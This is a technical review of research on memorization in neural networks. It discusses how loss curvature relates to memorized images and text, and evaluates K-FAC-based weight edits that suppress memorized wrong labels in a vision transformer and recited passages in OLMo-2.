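Sule and colleagues also define a memorization score for generators: the change in an image's log-probability when it is part of the training set. They do not bound this score by curvature alone, because the loss only approximates the log-probability. For the corresponding change in loss, M, they derive

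|M| ≤ C + (3/2)κd² + (2ρ/3)d³ + εd,

where d is the distance to the nearest other training image and κ is the squared size of the input Hessian in a model trained without the image. The term ε is small when training has nearly converged. As in the theorem for classifiers, the constant C can grow with the number of training images. Sule and colleagues call the bound "a plausibility argument".

To test this, they removed the ten most copied images from sets of 128 and 1,024 pictures and trained new models. With the larger set, this lowered both the share of copies and the average curvature. They then subtracted the new model's loss on the ten removed images from the original model's. The difference fell, levelled off and fell again, and the new model's curvature on those images followed roughly the same course until late in training.

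They interpret this as support for the bound, but a falling difference means that the original model has memorized the images more strongly. Curvature therefore fell as memorization grew. This is consistent with an upper bound, but it counts against using curvature to track the memorization of one image over time. The test also included only heavily copied images, so it cannot show whether curvature separates them from images that the model rarely copies.

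### Sharpness of the learned density

*Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (Jeon, Kim and No, 2025) uses a different Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density. The density measures how likely each image is under the model at a given noise level. A memorized image sits on a narrow peak of this density, where the Hessian has large negative eigenvalues.

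They trained a model on many handwritten 3s and many copies of one 9. The memorized 9 had more and larger negative eigenvalues than the 3s, even at the first step of generation. They then tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, on 500 prompts known to reproduce training images and 500 other prompts. Their measure, which compares the density with and without the prompt, identified 98.2% of the memorized prompts with a false-positive rate of 1%, using only the first generation step and four attempts per prompt.

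This success is compatible with the failure to predict copy counts, because Jeon and colleagues used sharpness to separate memorized prompts from ordinary ones, whereas Sule and colleagues tried to predict how often a model copies images it has already memorized. Both measures depend on whether the model's output follows changes in its input, since the Hessian of the log-density is −K/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and K is the same as above.

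Jeon and colleagues also reduced copying by choosing starting noise from less sharp regions. This does not change the weights, so the model still holds the memorized images but is less likely to generate them.

### From input curvature to weight curvature

Merullo and colleagues cite the work of Garg, Ravikumar and Jeon as research on curvature "as a function of a model's weights", but all three measured curvature with respect to the input images. For a network's first layer, one can work out when curvature with respect to the weights ranks examples in the same order as curvature with respect to the images.

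Let z = Wx be the first layer's output for an image x, and let H be the Hessian of the loss on that image with respect to z. If the image affects the loss only through z, a small change dx in the image changes z by W dx, and a small change dW in the weights changes it by dW x. The two Hessians are therefore

input: WᵀHW

weights: H ⊗ xxᵀ.

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, so the entry for the weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is Hᵢₖxⱼxₗ. Both formulas are exact because z is linear in the image and in the weights.

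The trace of the input Hessian is tr(HWWᵀ) and that of the weight Hessian is ‖x‖²tr(H). The two traces rank examples identically if all the images have the same length and WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity, which means the layer passes on changes equally in every output direction. Otherwise the rankings can differ. For example, if one image is twice as long as another and has the same H, its weight curvature is four times as high but its input curvature is the same.

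The weights can also make input curvature and weight curvature rank two images in opposite orders. Suppose W is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and two images of length 1 have diagonal matrices H with entries (1, 0) and (0, 4). The first image has higher input curvature than the second (9 versus 4) but lower weight curvature (1 versus 4).

An inequality nevertheless gives some support for using input curvature as evidence about the weights. For the Gauss-Newton part of H, which has no negative eigenvalues,

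weight trace ≥ (‖x‖²/‖W‖²) × input trace,

where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. Very high input curvature thus implies high curvature in the first layer's weights, unless the image is very short. Sule and colleagues use a similar inequality between input and weight gradients in their proof.

The converse does not hold. In a network with 784 inputs and 2,048 first-layer units, the first layer's possible outputs z fill at most 784 dimensions when W is fixed. Curvature in the other 1,264 or more dimensions does not affect the input Hessian, but changing W can move z in those directions.

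The inequality is also weaker for deeper layers, such as those that Merullo and colleagues edit. For these layers, x is the layer's incoming signal, and the Gauss-Newton input Hessian becomes (WB)ᵀH(WB), where B contains the derivatives of that signal with respect to the image. B differs between images, so an image can have high input curvature because earlier layers amplify small changes to it, even if the loss is not especially sharp in the deeper layer's weights. Connections that skip the layer add further terms.

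Even when the two measures rank examples identically, only weight curvature shows the effect of averaging. Suppose 1,000 images are perpendicular unit vectors, and each has H = 10hhᵀ, where h is the same unit vector for all of them and Wᵀh also has length 1. Every image then has an input curvature of 10 along Wᵀh, and the average over all the images is also 10.

In weight space, image i has a curvature of 10 along the matrix hxᵢᵀ. The other 999 images have none because their dot product with xᵢ is zero, so the average over all 1,000 images is 0.01. Input curvature does not reflect this thousandfold drop, so it cannot explain why memories are stored in flat weight directions.

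Moving along Wᵀh changes the image, here in the same way for every image, whereas moving along hxᵢᵀ changes each of the network's weights by an amount that depends on the image. Editing a network to remove a memory requires a direction in the weights, like hxᵢᵀ.

### Measuring one example in the weights

Testing whether memorized examples are sharp in the weights requires a weight-based score for each example. Garg and colleagues mention 2018 work by Johnson and Guestrin and by Katharopoulos and Fleuret that uses an example's gradient to judge its importance, but they include no such measure in their own comparison with memorization scores. The comparison therefore cannot show whether input curvature matches those scores better than a weight-based measure would.

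For the first layer, the weight gradient on one example is gxᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to z. Its squared length is ‖g‖²‖x‖². With the recorded label, this is the trace of the example's empirical Fisher matrix. Averaging the squared length over labels sampled from the model's predictions estimates the trace of the true Fisher matrix. The same calculation works in deeper fully connected layers, with x replaced by the layer's input. Each sampled label requires one backward pass, so ten labels would take about as much computation as the ten random vectors used by Garg and colleagues.

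Other things being equal, a mislabeled image in a two-class problem would have its highest empirical Fisher score before the network learns the label, and its highest true Fisher score halfway through learning it. Averaging either score over training would bring back the problem with learning speed, because slowly learned examples would have high scores for more epochs.

A better test of the averaging argument would use the finished network and sampled labels. It would compare mislabeled images with the others, both with and without the factor p(1 − p), to determine whether saturation hides a difference between them. But the trace is only a total for each image, so it cannot be used to identify the weight directions that store the image.

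## A vision transformer trained with wrong labels

In October 2025, Merullo and colleagues proposed that averaging over many examples reverses the usual link between memorization and sharpness. They argue that directions shared by many examples have moderate curvature for all of them, so after averaging, "memorization directions are actually flatter than generalizing directions".

They tested this claim by removing the flattest directions from language models and from an image classifier trained with some wrong labels. The classifier's results are easier to interpret because every memorized image also has a correct label that the network could give instead.

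### How K-FAC estimates curvature

The classifier is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector called a token. Its layers alternate between attention, which passes information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately with two weight matrices. The edit changes only the MLPs.

In ViT-Base, the size they used, each of these matrices has about 2.4 million weights, so its exact Fisher matrix would have about 5.6 trillion entries. K-FAC replaces it with two matrices with about 10 million entries in total. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced the method to speed up training. Dangel and colleagues list later uses, including pruning and merging models and tracing a model's behaviour to its training data.

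For a weight matrix W, let a be the vector that enters it and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that leaves it. The gradient with respect to the weights is then gaᵀ. K-FAC uses two averages over the data:

A = average of aaᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ.

A is the activation matrix. G, which earlier stood for the Gauss-Newton matrix, is the gradient matrix here. The Fisher matrix for W is approximately G ⊗ A.

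To compute g, one samples a label from the model's predictions and treats it as correct. Martens and Grosse found that one sample per input was enough in practice. Using the recorded labels instead would approximate the empirical Fisher matrix, which can behave very differently in optimization, according to *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023). Because the labels are sampled, the curvature estimate needs no labeled data, so it cannot use any information about which labels are wrong.

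The approximation is easiest to see along a single direction uvᵀ, where u and v have length 1. The exact Fisher curvature in this direction is the average of (u·g)²(v·a)². K-FAC multiplies two separate averages instead:

average of (u·g)² × average of (v·a)².

The two agree if the sizes of an example's gradient and activation along these directions are unrelated. Martens and Grosse call this step "a major approximation", and it can be especially inaccurate for directions that few examples use. The version used here also ignores any curvature that involves more than one weight matrix.

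### Removing the flattest components

The edit has five steps:

1. Find the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ.
2. Rotate the weights into these two bases by computing Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ for each pair. The original matrix is the sum of the components Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ.
3. Rank the pairs by their estimated curvature, λᵢμⱼ.
4. Keep pairs from the top of the ranking until their curvatures add up to a chosen share of the total.
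5. Set the remaining coefficients to zero and rotate back.

Suppose G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 3 and 1. The four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. With a threshold of 75%, the edit has to keep at least 15. The first pair contributes 12 and the second brings the sum to 16, so the edit keeps these two and deletes the pairs with curvatures 3 and 1.

The edit chooses which coefficients to delete by curvature alone and ignores their size. If the four coefficients are 2, 0.5, 3 and 1, it keeps the 0.5 and deletes the 3. On a quadratic estimate (½ × curvature × coefficient²), deleting the 3 raises the loss by ½ × 3 × 3² = 13.5, whereas deleting the 0.5 would have raised it by only ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5. Optimal Brain Damage takes size into account, so it would have kept the 3 and deleted the 0.5. Ranking by curvature alone may do more damage than necessary, but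 it tests more directly whether memories lie in flat directions.

Keeping 75% of the curvature can also require very few components. For instance, if the eigenvalues of both matrices fell in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, 12 of the 2.4 million components would be enough.

### What the network forgot and what it recovered

Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the ImageNet training images and trained ViT-Base (86 million parameters) for 300 epochs. They estimated A and G from 10,000 training images. Among the layer choices they tested, they got the best results by editing the first and last MLPs together (layers 0 and 11), keeping 75% of the curvature in each matrix. The four edited matrices contain about 11% of the network's weights.

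For comparison, they edited the same layers using singular value decomposition (SVD), which needs no data and ranks the components of a matrix by how strongly each amplifies its input.

| Network | Wrong labels reproduced | True labels given for the same images | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD edit | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| K-FAC edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

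The K-FAC edit erased nearly all the wrong labels, and the network then usually gave the true ones. Damage alone could have erased the wrong labels, but it would not explain why the network usually gave the true ones. The network must have kept enough general knowledge to classify most of these images correctly, and the memorized labels had been overriding it. Stephenson and colleagues had seen a similar recovery when they reset the weights of a network's last layers to their values from earlier in training.

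The edited network correctly classified 66.5% of the mislabeled images and 71.7% of the validation images, so it performed on the mislabeled images almost as if it had never been trained on them. Goodfire describes the edit as a form of regularization because it removes overfitted structure and improves accuracy on new images.

The size of that improvement is less certain, because Merullo and colleagues give the unedited network's validation accuracy as 68.7% where they describe its training but as 67.0% in the comparison above. The edit therefore gained either 3.0 or 4.7 percentage points. The same kind of network trained without wrong labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered between a third and a half of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels.

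The three measures in the table don't cover the training images with correct labels. The network may have memorized some unusual ones among these too, and losing them would be harmful. If accuracy on the correctly labeled training images also fell to around 72%, the edit would have erased almost everything the network had learned about particular images, including correct labels.

The curvature estimate is also less certain for the first MLP, because it uses activations and gradients from only the CLS token, an extra token whose final state the classifier reads. This loses nothing in the last MLP, where the patch tokens can no longer affect the prediction. But in the first MLP, the edited weights also process 196 patch tokens, whose effect on the loss is missing from the estimate. A direction there may look flat only because the CLS token hardly uses it. The gain in validation accuracy suggests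 that the edit removed little of general importance, but the evidence that memories lie in truly flat directions is stronger for the last layer than for the first.

### How much depends on curvature

The SVD edit, which doesn't use curvature, reduced the recall of wrong labels to the same level as the K-FAC edit. It kept only 5% of the components in the chosen layers. The K-FAC edit preserved more accuracy, leaving true-label accuracy 7.6 points higher and validation accuracy 3.9 points higher than the SVD edit did.

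The fall in recall from 81.6% to 3.5% is weak evidence for the claim about curvature. Memorizing many unrelated labels probably takes many components, so almost any edit that keeps only a few components could erase the memorized labels. The better evidence is that ranking by curvature preserves more of the network's general ability when both methods erase the same number of memories.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two rankings may partly agree, because the input directions that carry the most signal (the top eigenvectors of A) may also be the ones that a trained matrix amplifies most. They did not test this directly.

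Deleting both MLPs entirely would also be a useful control. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a signal that bypasses it, so a network can sometimes work fairly well without a layer. If deleting both MLPs had nearly the same effect as the K-FAC edit, the experiment would show that the memories are in those layers but give little evidence about which directions within them matter. Another useful control would be to delete random components, with the same total change in the weights as the K-FAC edit.

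Measurements on the unedited network also support the role of curvature. Merullo and colleagues projected the vectors entering each layer onto the eigenvectors of A and compared mislabeled images with correctly labeled ones. In the last layer, correctly labeled images activated the top 10% of eigenvectors more than twice as strongly as mislabeled images did. There was no such difference for the singular vectors. Mislabeled images thus make less use of the directions that matter most on average.

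The activation measurements were repeated on networks that differed only in weight decay, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.6. Stronger weight decay generally gave a clearer separation between the top and bottom of the curvature spectrum, with a large jump at around 0.3, the value used in the main experiment. The separation between singular vectors also grew, but less sharply.

The paper connects this to an earlier finding by Yunis and colleagues that weight decay concentrates a network's matrices in fewer singular directions. A plausible explanation is that weight decay penalizes using many directions for the same purpose. Features that serve many images would then move into a few steep directions, leaving the flatter ones mostly to exceptions. Whatever the reason, memorization does not always separate this cleanly, and the edit might work less well on a network trained with little weight decay.

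### Dilution or saturation

The experiment found memories in directions with low estimated curvature on average, but it did not measure the weight curvature of any single memorized image. It therefore cannot show whether those directions are flat because of dilution, because of saturation, or because the memorized images were missing from the sample.

K-FAC provides a partial check for saturation, because confidence affects only one of its two matrices. When the network is nearly certain of its answer, the sampled label usually matches the prediction and g is small, which reduces G. The activations in A are the same whether the network gives its answer a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. Saturation therefore cannot by itself explain why mislabeled images activate the top eigenvectors of A less strongly, although it can affect how pairs rank by the product of λ and μ.

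However, this comparison is between two groups, and averaging dilutes a direction's curvature less when many images share that direction. A tenth of the images had wrong labels. If all of them used the same direction and no other image did, averaging would reduce its curvature only tenfold. If just one image in a sample of 10,000 used a direction, averaging would reduce its curvature 10,000-fold. The activation measurements cannot distinguish between a few directions shared by mislabeled images and thousands of directions each used by a single image.

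The indirect evidence on confidence is mostly against saturation as the main cause. That explanation requires the network to be more confident about its memorized labels than about its other answers. But even after 300 epochs, the unedited network did not reproduce 18.4% of the wrong labels, so it had not fitted them completely.

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reports a related pattern for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. Over the first 50 epochs, the mislabeled images contributed nearly as much total gradient norm as all the correctly labeled ones, so the average gradient of a mislabeled image was about eight or nine times as large as that of a correctly labeled one. A large gradient usually means that the network is not yet confident in the label it is being trained on.

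Weight decay is a reason to expect lower confidence on memorized images at the end of training too. It pulls every weight towards zero, so a weight can stay large only if the gradient of the loss opposes this pull. Many images contribute to that gradient when they share a weight. When a weight serves only one memorized image, that image must produce the whole gradient, which is possible only if the network remains less certain about it.

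This effect can cancel most of the dilution. An example has two classes, 1,000 training examples, and outputs that change by 10 per unit step in a weight. The ordinary examples share one weight, and a memorized example has its own. Training includes a penalty of 0.00005 times the square of each weight and runs until the slopes of the loss and the penalty balance. The memorized example settles at p = 0.995, and the ordinary ones reach about 0.99999. The average curvature is 0.0005 along the private direction and 0.0011 along the shared one. The shared direction has only about twice the curvature, although averaging alone would have given it 1,000 times as much.

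Real images vary much more in difficulty, and many ordinary ones stay well below p = 0.99999. This keeps the curvature of shared directions high. But in a classifier with weight decay, differences in confidence may narrow the gap between private and shared directions rather than cause it.

Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, followed the gradients of mislabeled images through training. They trained two convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, took each image's gradient for the last layer, and subtracted the mean. They then computed the effective rank of these gradients, which measures how many directions they spread over. It is 10 if they spread equally over ten directions.

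The effective rank rose while the networks memorized wrong labels and fell after they had fitted them. In the experiments with artificial noise, on average between 69% and 96% of the 100 images that added most to the effective rank at its peak had wrong labels. Since the effective rank increases when gradients add to weak or unused directions, this supports the idea that mislabeled images depend on directions that other images use little.

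The later fall in effective rank shows that the state of training matters too. If all the gradients had shrunk equally, the effective rank would not have changed, so either the gradients of mislabeled images shrank more than the rest or they became more alike. But Bathula and Joshi used recorded labels, whose gradients disappear faster than sampled-label curvature as the model fits an image well, so the fall does not establish that saturation flattened the directions in Merullo and colleagues' experiment.

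One result is evidence against the simplest version of dilution. In the first layer of a smaller network with 10% wrong labels, Bernstein and colleagues found that mislabeled and correctly labeled images contributed in a constant ratio across the whole spectrum. If the flattest directions were mostly specific to mislabeled images, those images should contribute a larger share there.

The eigenvectors from the edit would allow a direct test with little extra computation. For a single mislabeled image, one can compute (u·g)²(v·a)² for every pair the edit deletes, using labels sampled from the unedited network, and sum the results. If dilution is the explanation, this sum should be much larger for the mislabeled image than for a typical image in the dataset. If the sum is small, repeating the calculation without the effect of confidence on g would test for saturation.

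## Text recited by OLMo-2

A network that forgets the wrong label it memorized for an image can give the correct label instead. Recited text leaves no such error to correct, because the memorized continuation is already the right one, so an edit succeeds if the model stops reciting but still predicts other text well. Merullo and colleagues tested their edit on recited text with the 7-billion-weight and 1-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data.

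They sampled text from the training data for their test with 64-token prompts and 48-token continuations, and kept the passages where the model's most likely next token was correct at all 48 positions. At each position the model was given the true preceding text rather than its own output, which can make recitation look more common than it is. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the first OLMo-7B in a similar way. The model recited only 634 of their 6,831 candidates when it had to write the continuation itself.

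However, their search tolerated some wrong tokens. If all 48 predictions are right, the model will write the same 48 tokens unaided, though small numerical differences between computers can change the output. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences they sampled from a published list of text memorized by the Pythia models. By contrast, the unedited OLMo-2 models recited 99.9% (7B) and 98.5% (1B) of their passages when retested.

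For the 7B model, the search gave 1,000 passages after Merullo and colleagues removed near-duplicates. They used half to tune the edits and half to test the results. They also tested the model on 512 historical quotations that they had not used for tuning, asking it to supply the last eight tokens of each. They estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens of training text.

### How strongly recited text uses flat directions

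Merullo and colleagues repeated the vision transformer activation measurements on the unedited language models, comparing how strongly memorized and clean text activate the eigenvectors of the activation matrix A. At layer 22 of the 7B model, memorized text activated the bottom half of the eigenvectors 23.1% more strongly than clean text did, while clean text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly than memorized text did.

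Curvature depends on the square of the activation, so a 23.1% difference in size corresponds to a difference of roughly 50% in curvature on the activation side. Private directions like those in the hundred-memory model would produce a far larger contrast, but this test could not have found them because it does not use the gradient side. The vectors entering these matrices have 4,096 entries in the 7B model, so there are only 4,096 activation directions, far too few for each memorized passage to have its own. The edit ranks about 45 million pairs per matrix, each made of an activation direction and a gradient direction, and a pair can be private to one passage even if many passages share its activation direction.

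The kind of text may also explain part of the difference. The published samples of memorized passages include HTML tutorials, website menus, Spanish verb tables and Bible verses. Such text might activate unusual directions even if the model had never memorized it. Comparing these passages with unmemorized tutorials and verb tables would show how much of the difference is due to memorization.

### What the edits removed

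In the 7B model, Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. They deleted the flattest components and kept 60% of the estimated curvature. They compared this edit with an SVD edit, which does not use curvature, and with BalancedSubnet, a supervised method from *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (2025). BalancedSubnet learns which individual weights to switch off so that the loss rises on a given set of memorized passages but stays low on clean text.

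| Model | Edit | Web passages recited exactly | Quotations completed exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B | K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B | SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B | K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B | SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

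Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts clean text. A value of 19 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. The K-FAC edit raised the 7B model's perplexity by 20%, to about that of the unedited 1B model. The edited model may therefore recite less partly because it is weaker overall. One could check this by counting how many of the 7B model's memorized passages the unedited 1B model recites.

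BalancedSubnet worked well on web passages like those it had been trained on but left most of the quotations intact. The K-FAC edit, which involved no training on particular passages, removed most of the web passages and most of the quotations. This is the experiment's best evidence that different memories share something an edit can target without a list of them. BalancedSubnet disturbed ordinary predictions less. It scored 0.97, and the other two edits 0.91, on a measure of how well the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the unedited model, where 1 is a perfect match. But when given memorized passages, the model edited with BalancedSubnet often repeated the word "measure", while the K-FAC version usually wrote a plausible alternative.

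Exact recitation is a fragile measure, because one wrong token in 48 counts as a failure. If an edit left each token with an independent 93% chance of being right, the model would recite only about 3% of the passages. The actual outputs differed from the true text far more than that example implies. After the K-FAC edit, turning the average output into the true text would have taken changes equal to about 70% of its length. But a single early mistake can change the rest of the output. Measuring the loss on each token, given the true text before it, would show how much of the passage the model can still predict.

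### The comparison with singular value decomposition

At 7B, the SVD edit worked about as well as the K-FAC edit, so it is hard to attribute the success there to curvature. After the two edits, the model still recited 17 and 15 of the 500 web passages (3.4% and 3.0%). It still recited about 82 quotations after the K-FAC edit and about 90 after the SVD edit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perplexity was also slightly lower with the SVD edit.

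If near-exact completions also count, there is some evidence in favour of K-FAC at 7B. With up to a quarter of the tokens allowed to differ, the model completed 23.8% of the quotations after the K-FAC edit and 30.4% after the SVD edit. However, it completed more of the web passages after the K-FAC edit (8.8%) than after the SVD edit (6.8%).

The difference on quotations is much clearer in the 1B model. Of about 650 quotations, roughly 180 remained after the K-FAC edit and roughly 257 after the SVD edit, a gap too wide to be chance. Perplexity was also lower after the K-FAC edit. The vision transformer, too, was more accurate after the K-FAC edit than after the SVD edit. Curvature seems to help in two of the three models, but not by enough to show that flatness is what identifies a memory.

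The two edits also differ in which matrices they change, not only in how they rank components. At 7B, the best SVD settings changed all three MLP matrices in layer 21, while the K-FAC edit changed two matrices in each of three later layers. A fairer comparison would apply both rankings to the same matrices and delete only the components on which they disagree. If memories depend on flatness, deleting flat components that the matrix amplifies strongly should reduce recitation more than deleting steep components that it amplifies weakly.

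An outside attempt to reproduce the 1B results, omrifahn's *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, does not settle the matter. In the project instructions, omrifahn notes that the original paper does not specify which layers to edit at 1B, and guesses layers 11 to 13. The instructions also name an earlier OLMo model instead of OLMo-2, and give only the original paper's figures, as targets. The project page includes a plan to multiply each component's curvature by the square of its coefficient, as Optimal Brain Damage does for single weights, but reports no results from that comparison.

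### Removal without curvature

Work on attention heads, the separate units in a transformer's attention layers, raises a similar doubt. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) learned which heads they could remove from a model without worsening its predictions of Wikipedia text. They used no memorized passages and no measure of curvature. In GPT-2-XL, removing 729 of 1,200 heads cut the number of memorized sequences the model recited from 5,540 to 473, in a test with 32-token prompts and continuations. Perplexity on other Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16, although some of that gain may come from fitting the model to Wikipedia.

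Removing the same number of heads at random left even fewer recited sequences, 330, but raised perplexity to 146.82. Evidently, it is easy to stop recitation but hard to do so without damaging the model's other abilities.

These results are consistent with the averaging argument. Removing a head moves the weights a long way in one direction. If this hardly changes the loss on ordinary text, the model's predictions on that text do not depend much on that direction, whatever the curvature at the original weights. The results also suggest that recitation depends on parts of the model that matter little for most text, and that looking for low curvature may be only one of several ways to find those parts.

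An edit may not need the gradient half of K-FAC. In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) remove a chosen concept using activations alone. They compute one matrix of activation products for examples of the concept and another for all other data. In the simplest case, where the two matrices have the same eigenvectors, the edit removes a share s/(s + r) of the weights' effect along each activation direction, where s is the total squared activation from the concept and r is the total from other data. With s = 9 and r = 1, it removes 90%. This worked for image classes such as cats in CIFAR-10, but it requires labeled examples, and a class shared by thousands of images is quite different from a memorized passage.

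*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) also uses both activations and gradients but keeps them paired, whereas K-FAC averages them separately. For each token that a model predicts better than a reference model with less exposure to the text, the method multiplies the activation by its own gradient and adds up the products. It corrects the model's activations as it generates text and leaves the weights unchanged. It suppressed memorized text about as well as strong existing methods. It does not test whether the directions it finds are flat, because it looks for directions that raise the likelihood of memorized text.

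The most direct independent support comes from small transformers that Bernstein and colleagues trained on sequences of numbers. Each sequence followed a hidden linear rule, y = w·x, which the model had to infer from the examples in its prompt. When the training data contained few rules, the models first learned to infer new rules, then lost part of this ability as they memorized the training rules. Bernstein and colleagues then edited the MLP in the second of three blocks, keeping only its steepest directions, which they found with the MLP's exact Fisher matrix instead of K-FAC. The edit improved predictions for new rules, recovering about half of the lost ability, and worsened predictions for memorized rules. The same edit to the attention weights worsened predictions for both.

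### Choosing where to edit

The K-FAC edit does not require a list of passages to delete, but Merullo and colleagues used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. They tried early, middle and late layers, in combinations of up to three, and thresholds from 60% to 90% of the curvature. Goodfire acknowledges this use of known memorized data and suggests that statistics of the dataset might eventually replace it. The results so far show that flat directions hold recited text in the layers where deleting those directions worked best, but this may not be true of other layers.

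A model may need many layers to recite a passage, and breaking any one of them could be enough to stop the recitation. A successful edit in layers 23 to 25 therefore does not mean that the passages are stored there. Eichin and colleagues found that the lower layers of the Pythia models were the most involved in memorization, and they stopped recitation by changing a small set of weights, mostly in those layers.

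Flat directions also affect more than recited text. The K-FAC edit lowered accuracy to 66–74% of its original level on arithmetic and 74–86% on factual questions without a source text, while logical reasoning stayed at 95–106%. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorized sums or calculates them with precise mechanisms that are rarely needed for other text. Both possibilities are consistent with the averaging argument, which implies only that few examples depend on a flat direction, so curvature alone cannot be used to distinguish a rare skill from a memorized example.

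### Whether the text can come back

Merullo and colleagues always had the model choose its most likely next token, so their test would count a passage as forgotten even if it had only dropped to second most likely. Hakimi and colleagues used a stricter test after editing up to five output vectors of MLP neurons for each passage. They generated 21 continuations, some by random sampling and some by a search for likely sequences, and counted a passage as recovered if any continuation came close to the original. They could still recover 24.45% of the 634 passages. The 3.4% in the table for the K-FAC edit is not comparable with this figure, and the edit might do better or worse on the stricter test.

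Changing the prompts also revealed some memorized text that had survived the edits. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation after the K-FAC edit rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. It rose similarly after the SVD edit, to 12.8 tokens, and after BalancedSubnet, to about 10.

Further training is a harder test, and Merullo and colleagues expect that memorized text could resurface under it. Research on removing knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B gives a reason to think that edits to flat directions might last longer than others. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, sorted the directions of the model's activations by variance and tracked them while they removed knowledge and then retrained the model on part of it. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along high-variance directions,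 but much less along low-variance ones. Their approximate formula for the share reversed is

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change in one direction, it reverses only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

They then aimed the removal at low-variance directions. The original model answered 57.6% of cybersecurity questions correctly. The best earlier combination of methods lowered this to 20.2%, and retraining raised it to 37.2%. With the new method added, accuracy was 25.9% after removal and 31.6% after retraining. The new method helped only slightly without a technique that also filters dominant directions out of the gradients.

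The K-FAC edit deletes many components with low-variance activations, so it may share some of this durability. But Xiao and colleagues measured variance on the material they wanted to remove, whereas the K-FAC edit uses a broad sample of training text. Their retraining test would suit OLMo-2 well. It would involve fine-tuning the edited model on half of the recited passages and checking whether it starts to recite the other half. Any such recovery would mean that the edit had hidden those passages rather than erased them, because one passage generally gives no information about another.

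A later method built on K-FAC does weaken under further training. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a set of examples to forget and computes the gradient that raises their loss. It then multiplies this gradient by the inverse of the Gauss-Newton matrix for data whose predictions should stay the same. This divides each part of the gradient by the curvature in its direction, so in the hundred-memory model an equally large gradient would move the weights 40 times as far along a private direction as along the shared one. In practice, the method adds a small constant to the curvature, which limits the largest steps. It removed hazardous knowledge and facts about invented authors with less damage to other outputs than earlier methods caused. Fine-tuning on various datasets brought some of the removed content back, but reapplying the saved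 weight change often suppressed it.

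## A small image network measured with the exact Fisher matrix

In a small network, researchers can compute a layer's Fisher matrix exactly and trace each part of it to single images. Bernstein and colleagues did this with ResNet-20, a convolutional network with about 270,000 weights, after making it memorize either noise images or wrong labels. They start from the simplest form of the averaging argument, in which every memorized example has private directions. Their experiments test this argument more directly than the edits of larger models do.

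### How the edit works

Each network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, until it gave the recorded label for every training image. One training set also contained 500 noise images, about 1% of the total. Their pixel values came from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 class, and their labels were random. In the other training set, 10% of the photographs had wrong labels, spread evenly over the nine incorrect classes.

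They computed each layer's Fisher matrix from all ten possible labels for each image, with no sampled labels and no Kronecker approximation. Each edit keeps the part of one layer's weights that lies along the top k eigenvectors, deletes the rest, and leaves the other layers unchanged. Deleting most of a layer's weights also changes the scale of its outputs, so they re-estimated the batch-normalization statistics after each edit. Otherwise, accuracy might fall just because the old statistics no longer matched the outputs.

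### Noise images in the first and last layers

When the edit kept only about 45 directions in the first layer, accuracy on the photographs was close to its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images was below 30%. The standard ResNet-20 has 432 weights in this layer, so the edit deleted about nine-tenths of the directions. Random guessing would give 10% on the noise images, so some memorization remained.

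The edit must have preserved most of what the network had stored about unusual training photographs. The unedited network classified all the training photographs correctly but only 84.3% of the test photographs, and accuracy on both sets was near its maximum at 45 directions. The edit therefore separated noise from photographs rather than memorized images from learned ones.

The noise images may be easy to separate because they look so different from photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a filter that detects fine differences between them responds weakly. It responds strongly to noise if the noise varies independently from pixel to pixel. By the averaging argument, the corresponding weight directions would be flat because the network hardly uses them for 99% of the images. But the network would use them for noise images in general, and deleting them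 would remove the detail it needs to tell one noise image from another.

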